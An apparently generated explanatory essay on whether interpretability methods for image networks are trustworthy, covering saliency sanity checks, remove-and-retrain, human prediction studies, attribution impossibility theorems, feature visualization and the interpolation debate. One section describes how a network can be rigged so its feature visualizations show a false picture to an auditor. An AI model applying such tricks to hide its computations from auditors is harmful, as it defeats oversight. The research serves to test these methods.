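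Heat maps can still resemble the image when a network's weights are scrambled. One reason is that integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets exactly zero, whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, only the digit can appear on the map. Another reason is the convolutional design. In a single layer of random filters, neighbouring pixels in a uniform patch of sky activate the same neurons and get the same gradient, while pixels along an outline do not, so outlines appear on the map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps.

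The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Elton's summary of these experiments, that saliency maps "show nearly the same output" when many layers are random or the labels scrambled, is therefore wrong about those two methods. It fairly describes Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM under random weights, and how integrated gradients looks to the eye. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

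### Objections to the scrambling test

The test assumes that a correct map for a trained network must differ from a map for a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) doubted this for the images that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The digit images contain only a digit, and most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A random network may respond to that object because there is nothing else to respond to, and the trained network should respond to it too. The two maps would then agree even if the method worked perfectly.

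Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right map was known in advance. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. A good map should mark the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both did so for the trained network, but marked both photographs for a random network. This is good evidence that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned, though it is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the scrambled-weights test may be too weak to separate useful methods from poor ones.

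Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized how the test is scored. A method passes if its maps before and after scrambling are dissimilar. Two unrelated images of random noise are about as dissimilar as images can be, so a method that produced fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. This matters in practice because the gradients of ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason the plain gradient did so well.

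Another problem is that a network's architecture can limit how much a faithful map should change when weights are scrambled. Suppose the bottom half of a network computes φ(x) and the top half computes g from that. If φ ignores a patch of lake, the output can't depend on the lake whether g is trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the patch dark in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer of one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its class scores still correlated with the original scores. A map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the network.

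The argument about φ explains why maps should survive partial scrambling, but it no longer applies once the scrambling has reached the bottom layer. Adebayo and colleagues report no change in Guided Backprop's maps even then. Still, the objections make it hard to rank methods with the test. Binder and colleagues instead covered image regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the network's output. In that test, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from scrambling.

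### Removing the important pixels

Covering up pixels seems a more direct test. If a heat map has found the pixels that matter, covering them should reduce the network's performance more than covering others. But a photograph with many grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the patches themselves rather than the loss of what they cover.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

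They therefore devised a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The method being tested ranks the pixels in every training and test image by importance. The researchers replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, train five networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measure their accuracy. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. They ran the test on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, with random rankings and an edge filter as controls.

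The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking on every collection and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each attribution before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy copies. If a pixel gets +3 on one copy and −3 on another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, and both variants give it 9. Pixels to which the network is very sensitive can therefore rank high even when the sign of their attribution keeps changing. This can't be the whole explanation, since squaring a single map without averaging gave results only slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues left the rest for future work. Elton mentions that they found one successful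 modified method, so his summary is more accurate here.

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Model A from the previous section diagnoses patients from x₁ alone, in data where x₂ always agrees with x₁. A perfect map of model A would give all the credit to x₁. But if someone deletes x₁ and retrains, the new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and remove pixels in several stages to reduce it. Nearby pixels in a photograph are highly redundant, so the poor scores show that the maps failed to find the information a network needs, but are weaker evidence that the maps misdescribed the original network.

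Later work also complicates the ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and included GradCAM, which was among the best methods. Integrated gradients did poorly despite its completeness.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

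How well a map does on these tests might not indicate how much its user learns from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They used film reviews and census records, not images, so their results bear on heat maps only indirectly.

Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics took part, and the analysis covers 2,166 answers from 39 sessions. In the "forward" test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and tried the new cases again. In the "counterfactual" test, they saw the model's output on a case and predicted its output on an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so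 students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

Of five kinds of explanation, LIME produced the clearest gain. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. On census records, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 9, from an average of about 71% without explanations. On film reviews it added only about one point. Explanations that show a similar known case, or prototype, produced the other significant gain, 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests, also with a wide margin of error. Elton mentions only the LIME result. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty, so these gains need confirmation.

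In one failure, a model rated a review positive for calling a film "bittersweet" but "rich with human events". LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights. When three of those words were changed, the model's answer flipped to negative, which nobody could have predicted from the weights. After seeing explanations of various kinds, the students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, each extra point was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This may matter most for heat maps, since people had so often chosen them by appearance.

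### An impossibility theorem

The functions f and g, which share an attribution but respond differently to a change in x, are a simple case of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only the attributions for an input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to δ. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor whether a watermark affects the reading of an X-ray.

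The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values more than δ away. A black image normally meets this condition, and so does a set of training examples with at least one distant value.
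- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain one with any chosen behaviour within δ of the input and simple straight-line pieces outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing (specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity). If a rule correctly flags at least 80% of the cases where the output depends on the feature, then for some models it will also wrongly flag at least 80% of the cases where it doesn't, which is no better than flagging 80% of all cases at random.

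The proof works by bending the function away from the input being explained. Let h(x) = x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5), which rises to 1.5 and then falls. At x = 2 its value is 1, so with a baseline of 0 it gets an attribution of 1, just like f and g. But raising x to 3 lowers h to 0, leaves f at 1, and raises g to 1.5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a suitable bend can always produce any attribution, whatever the function does near the input.

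A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising a feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may rarely have such inconvenient bends, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on ten trained networks for each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data such as credit records, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, while people reading a heat map usually care about a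 whole region.

The theorem leaves a good deal possible. All common methods are correct for a linear model. The plain gradient is perfectly reliable for sufficiently small changes, since that is what a slope measures. And anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see what happens. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε, then n random trials find it with probability

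1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. For a modern computer that is affordable, but checking every region of a large photograph this way would not be.

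*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and a computer has checked the proof. When features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair undecided) at once. For example, one of models A and B relies on x₁ and the other on x₂. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is therefore wrong about one model, and a faithful ranking must change when retraining turns A into B. A hospital with one fixed network can give up stability and keep the faithful ranking.

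### What heat maps are good for now

Recent studies still use heat maps widely, but they also test them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in order of importance and measured how much confidence the network kept, so lower scores are better. When they painted the patches black, random deletion scored 0.355 and the five methods that explain a particular diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so these methods looked no better than random deletion. They then removed patches by stopping the transformer from attending to them, which avoids adding black squares that could themselves affect its output. Random deletion now scored 0.512, GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.336, and the other three of these five methods scored above 0.41.

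So most of the apparent failure came from how the patches were deleted, the same problem that had led Hooker and colleagues to retrain. GradCAM's good results here are also consistent with its results in the scrambling tests and on CIFAR-10. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking may differ for more accurate classifiers. On a scan with a malignant tumour, most methods marked the lesion, including several that scored much worse than GradCAM. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that doctors should not judge a map by whether it looks medically plausible.

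*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains why marking the right object and being faithful to the network are different things. If a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, a faithful map will mark the surroundings and score lower for missing the object. For example, the best map of one of the skin-cancer networks that used ink marks would highlight the ink and score badly at finding the lesion. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), "faithful" itself has several different meanings. One measure checks only whether the attributions add up to the change in output, and integrated gradients passes it automatically for f, g and h.

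Researchers still treat the scrambling test as a minimum requirement, despite criticism of it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer with built-in maps, and the maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) combined it with deletion tests on 200 images and a random control. Scrambling the top of that network made its GradCAM maps nearly uniform. The researchers preferred GradCAM to a newer version, whose neater maps closely followed the fingers, because the network used evidence from the whole hand. Each map cell covered 16 × 16 pixels, so the map could show that the network was responding to the hand but could not distinguish adjacent fingers.

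A heat map that has passed such tests can show roughly which parts of an image a particular network relies on, and that is often enough to catch a shortcut. If the map for a skin-cancer network highlights ink, a hospital can erase the ink from the photographs, run the network again and see whether the diagnoses change.

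## Synthetic images of what a neuron responds to

A heat map concerns a network's response to one image. To find out what a neuron responds to in general, researchers often use feature visualisation, which creates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

They start with random noise and, as for the simplest heat map, calculate a slope for each pixel, this time the slope of the neuron's activation. They then change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), each step changes the image x to

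x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

where f(x) is the neuron's activation and η sets the size of the step.

We can treat the inputs *a* and *b* of the neuron h₁ = ReLU(2a − 2b), from the small network that measures distance, as two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the activation is 0.2, and its slopes in *a* and *b* are 2 and −2. With η = 0.05, one step gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, which raises the activation to 0.6. After a few more steps, the first pixel is fully bright, the second is fully dark, and the activation has reached its maximum of 2.

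### What the constraints add

On a real image network, this procedure mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the resulting images as a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem and compares the patterns to those in adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network.

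Researchers therefore add constraints. One way is to maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets its strength. Olah and colleagues describe three families of constraint. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. The second randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses another model that has learned what real images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the other model.

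Olah and colleagues made their own pictures in 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also built the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels. A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of real images and adjusts only how the waves line up.

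A synthetic image is recognisable partly because of choices about how to generate it that have nothing to do with the neuron. Even if it looks fairly natural, it can be far from any real input, since it usually activates the neuron much more strongly than any photograph does.

The main argument for synthetic images is that photographs show both what activates a neuron and things that merely accompany it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A synthetic image should contain only feathers.

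A single picture may still mislead. Olah and colleagues visualised a neuron and got what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several pictures and optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

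### A neuron with a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an older image classifier that much of this research has studied. It has an output neuron F for feathers and another, D, for doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and connected the three roughly like this:

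- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, say 100. Suppose D is 3 and F is 8. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8, and the new neuron A behaves exactly like the feather neuron. During visualisation, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0, and A behaves like the doughnut neuron. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, even though doughnuts in photographs don't affect A's activation. The classifier can easily distinguish the two cases because an image that started as noise differs clearly from a photograph at every step of the visualisation.

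When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make a neuron's picture show the *Mona Lisa*. In another network, ResNet-50, they used components that stay at zero unless the activation is higher than any photograph produces, instead of a classifier. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

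This matters if a company wants to hide something from an auditor, but *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) points out that an auditor who inspects the architecture could easily find the extra parts. It describes a way to manipulate the pictures by fine-tuning, which leaves no conspicuous additions.

Most networks have no such trick built in, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For the output neurons, whose correct meaning is known, they compared the activations that synthetic and natural images produce in each earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of the same class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

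They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't quite establish this conclusion. Any two photographs share properties that a synthetic image lacks, such as ordinary lighting, and this difference could hide some features that the synthetic cat shares with real cats. The test also covered only output neurons, while researchers mostly use visualisation to study neurons inside the network.

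### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to help someone predict a neuron's activation on a new image. They assumed a perfect method, which shows the user the images that produce the neuron's highest and lowest possible activations and gives the values of those activations.

Visualising the inputs that minimise and maximise a neuron's activation is not enough to explain even a simple weighted sum. Suppose one neuron computes 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and another computes 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both neurons reach their minimum of 0 when both inputs are 0 and their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, so their visualisations are identical. But when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. From the visualisations alone, a user can't tell whether the activation for this input is closer to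 the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. Always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range, and no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error without strong knowledge about the neuron, for example that it is a linear function of a single input. If the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to another, the pictures can at least show whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

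Like Bilodeau's theorem about heat maps, this result concerns the worst case. It leaves open how much people learn from visualisations of the neurons that training actually produces.

### Experiments with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates a unit of InceptionV1. A unit here is one convolutional filter, with its activation averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others.

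In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. The participants, 323 crowd workers and two experts, had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

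| Task | Synthetic examples | Natural examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Same task, second experiment, 23 people | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same, with only one strongly activating example | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the covered copy | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more in the first task and about as much in the second. Participants in the first task were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Scores were only slightly, and not significantly, higher for units hand-picked for their clear visualisations, the kind of selection Elton had complained about in papers.

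The test images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage, though Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how networks respond to natural images. The result of the covering task is harder to dismiss, because viewers had to separate the cause from its surroundings, and synthetic images should help most with that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. By that measure, the synthetic images improved correct predictions by about 8 percentage points and the photographs by 6 or 7, a difference well within the margin of error.

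In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether larger and newer networks are easier to understand. They repeated the first task on 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With natural examples, people scored about 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than natural ones in every network where the researchers tested them.

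Those scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. People had therefore learned something about what activates a unit most, but much less about its ordinary behaviour, as one would expect from the theorem.

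The 80% figure was misleadingly high for another reason. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 led by 83% to 80% in the original study, but the vision transformer comes out ahead when scores are measured from these baselines. This problem probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, because that advantage also appeared when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones.

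Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heat maps, then either clicked where a feature would appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Across six vision transformers, 377 people gave 13,400 usable responses. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicking score was 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. The networks with clearer features were those whose features responded to small, well-defined regions, although six networks is a small sample for finding such patterns.

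### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation alone will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and saw it as one tool among several. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming what a neuron does.

*Curve Detectors* studies neurons in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. It starts from visualisations that show curves, and treats them as evidence that curves activate the neurons. That evidence is weak alone, since the same test would wrongly identify the altered feather neuron as a doughnut detector. But the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their radius, colour, brightness and texture to see whether the neurons still responded. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built artificial neurons by hand on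 the same principles. These responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The visualisations helped the researchers decide what to look for, but most of the support for their mechanistic explanation came from the weights and experiments.

### Better pictures and written descriptions

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) improves on these images. It adjusts a synthetic image until the activations it produces in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. This discourages an image filled with fifty dog eyes, because it produces too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, which helps keep grass out of the image for a neuron that detects beaks.

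Görgün and colleagues tested how recognisable the pictures were by using CLIP to classify them. For ResNet-50, CLIP identified the correct class for 67% of VITAL's pictures and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the correct class. The theorem about maxima doesn't cover this method, but the reference photographs reintroduce part of the original problem. They help make a picture recognisable, so its clarity is only limited evidence about what the neuron responds to.

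Other recent work keeps the older method but changes what it visualises. *SALVE* (2025) creates images for features found by a sparse autoencoder (explained in a later section) rather than for single neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) visualises the group of neurons that contributed to a decision and uses the image to produce an explanation in words.

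Written descriptions have an advantage over pictures because a computer can score them by how well they predict a neuron's activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two main systems. In OpenAI's, from 2023, GPT-4 reads examples that activate a neuron and writes a description, and a model then uses it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. A later system, Delphi, costs about 150 times less because it predicts only whether the neuron will respond to a given example. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the idea to images with text. A model is given up to five strongly activating examples, completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...", and then tries to distinguish new activating examples from random ones. Adding heat maps to the examples typically raised the score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

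Borowski and colleagues gave people the same kind of test, and both versions can be too easy in the same way. If a neuron responds only to grey cats and the other examples are random, the description "animals" may score quite well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate such scores and proposes checks to remove or separate them.

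A more demanding test is to create new images from the description. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, did this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. They searched 1.2 million photographs for the 15 predicted to activate a neuron most and the 15 predicted to activate it least. A language model described what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. For 96% of the 205 neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, the new pictures produced a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. Random photographs did so for only about 10% of neurons.

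The descriptions therefore captured enough for the network to predict strong responses from the neurons, although no monkey saw the new pictures. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron also worked for 98% of V4 neurons, but for only 56% of neurons in V1, an earlier stage that responds to simpler patterns such as edges. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of these patterns may be too simple to put into words.

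## Curve fitting and the question whether networks learn rules

Pictures and descriptions of neurons are most useful if a network has learned something general, such as what fur looks like. Elton doubted that networks do this. His fourth premise was that it is misleading to say a network extracts features such as a cat's whiskers, when it is really fitting "a highly flexible function to do interpolation between nearby points".

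### A parabola without its formula

Elton took his main example from *Direct-fit to nature*, by the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020). They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", which means adjusting a very flexible model to many examples without finding the rule behind them.

Suppose some data follow y = x² with a little noise, and the training examples cover x from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. Nearest neighbour, a very simple local method, finds the training example closest to a new x and predicts the same y. For x = 1.23 it uses the example at 1.2 and predicts about 1.44, close to the true value of 1.51. For x = 5 the closest example is at 3, so it predicts about 9, although the true value is 25. It makes the same prediction for x = 10, where the true value is 100. The method predicts fairly well between −3 and 3 without ever finding the formula.

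To test the idea that the parabola illustrates, Hasson and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. The network had three layers of 300 neurons and about 180,600 weights. It did as well as the sine formula on new points in the same range, but failed on points outside it, out to −15 and 15. They trained another network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out 3 and 4. It could continue waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not of 1, 2, 5 or 6.

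Hasson and colleagues do not see this as much of a defect. They replaced the sine wave outside the interval from −5 to 5 with an arbitrary wandering curve and retrained the first network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It learned the new curve, which has no simple formula. They argue that, with enough varied data, almost every new case falls among those the network has already seen. One face-recognition network trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people can recognise people it never saw in training. They expect the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western faces.

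Elton drew a harsher conclusion, that networks have "no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution". The sine wave is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a network's design also limits how it can continue a curve. A network with one input and ReLU neurons can only produce a chain of straight segments, and its output continues in a straight line after the last bend. It could not follow a parabola or a sine wave indefinitely, whatever it had learned. But the small network that measures the distance between *a* and *b* needs only straight segments, so its weights give the right answer for 1,000 and 7 as well as for 7 and 3, even if no training example went above 10.

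### Random labels and double descent

Elton had two main reasons to think that large networks work by direct fit. One was an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced all the labels on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes, with random ones. With the same training settings, networks learned to give every training image its random label. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still made no errors on the training images, and their error rate on new images approached 90% as the share of random labels grew.

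These networks have enough capacity to memorise an entire training set, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that a network has learned anything general.

Elton's other reason was double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. The trade-off described in textbooks predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few adjustable numbers misses the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recounts that Belkin and colleagues brought double descent to wide attention in 2019 and that Nakkiran and colleagues studied it in deep networks, although Opper and colleagues had described it by 1989. Elton suggests that it took so long to notice in deep learning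 partly because people often stop training early, which can hide the peak.

The peak arises because only one setting of the weights fits the data when a model is just barely able to fit it. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from instruments that each measure it with some error. In its only training case, the true value is 1 and its one instrument reads 0.2. The only weight that fits is 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. When the true value is next 1 and the instrument reads it correctly, the model outputs 5.

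If we add three more instruments, which read 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 in the training case, many sets of four weights fit that case exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are about 0.06, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.31. When all four instruments read 1, the model outputs 0.97. Both models fit their training data perfectly, but the larger one spreads its prediction over several weights, so one bad reading causes much less error.

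Deep networks often operate beyond the peak, where they fit all their training examples and still do well on new ones. Elton took this to mean that they interpolate smoothly between training points, without the wild swings of an overfitted curve and without learning a general rule.

### From a perfect fit to a missing rule

The step from "fits every point" to "has no rule inside" needs another premise. Take just seven points on the parabola, at x = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, without noise. At least three models fit them all exactly:

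- nearest neighbour, which predicts 9 at x = 5
- y = x², which predicts 25
- y = x² + 0.01 × x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)(x² − 9), which predicts about 428

The long product in the last formula is zero at all seven points, so it doesn't change the values there. A perfect fit could therefore come from a local lookup, the right rule, or a wrong rule that is badly off elsewhere. To find out which of these a network resembles, researchers have to test it far from the training data or examine how it computes its answers.

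A network's ability to memorise random labels likewise does not show that it memorises correct ones. A network that fits random labels must have memorised them, because there is no pattern to find. But as Hasson and colleagues point out, the same network also reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the training images when the labels are correct, and then it does well on new images too.

Wilson gives a different explanation of both findings. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still prefer simpler solutions among those that fit, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The example is a long polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, trained to minimise

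error on the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²

where γ is greater than 1, so weights on higher powers of x cost more. With γ = 2, the formula x² costs 2² × 1² = 4. Multiplying out the long formula above gives terms up to x⁷, and its cost is about 6.8. Both fit the seven points, so training favours x² over the long formula, but it could still use the higher powers if the data required them. Wilson shows that a polynomial of order 150 with this kind of preference fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly, much as Zhang's networks did.

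Most networks have no such penalty in their objective, but Wilson argues that size has a similar effect. Once many settings of the weights fit the data, error no longer distinguishes them. As the network grows, simple solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers chose weights at random until they found some that fitted the data. The resulting networks were competitive with normally trained ones on new data. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a tutorial, also attributes the second descent to well-chosen preferences of this kind. It adds that researchers have produced curves with any number of peaks by combining different data and preferences.

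If Wilson is right that the second fall in error comes from finding simpler solutions, double descent is poor evidence for Elton's view. But it isn't good evidence that networks learn rules either. A simple solution in Wilson's sense may be one with small weights or one that compresses into a small file, and a smooth curve through the data can be simple in both senses. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee success outside the data. If the true curve stopped being a parabola at x = 3, the formula x² would fail at 5 too.

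### What counts as interpolation

"Interpolation" has more than one meaning, which is part of the trouble. In work on double descent, a model interpolates if it fits its training data exactly. In ordinary usage, interpolating means estimating a value between known values. The formula x² fits the seven points exactly, but it gets 25 without using neighbouring points.

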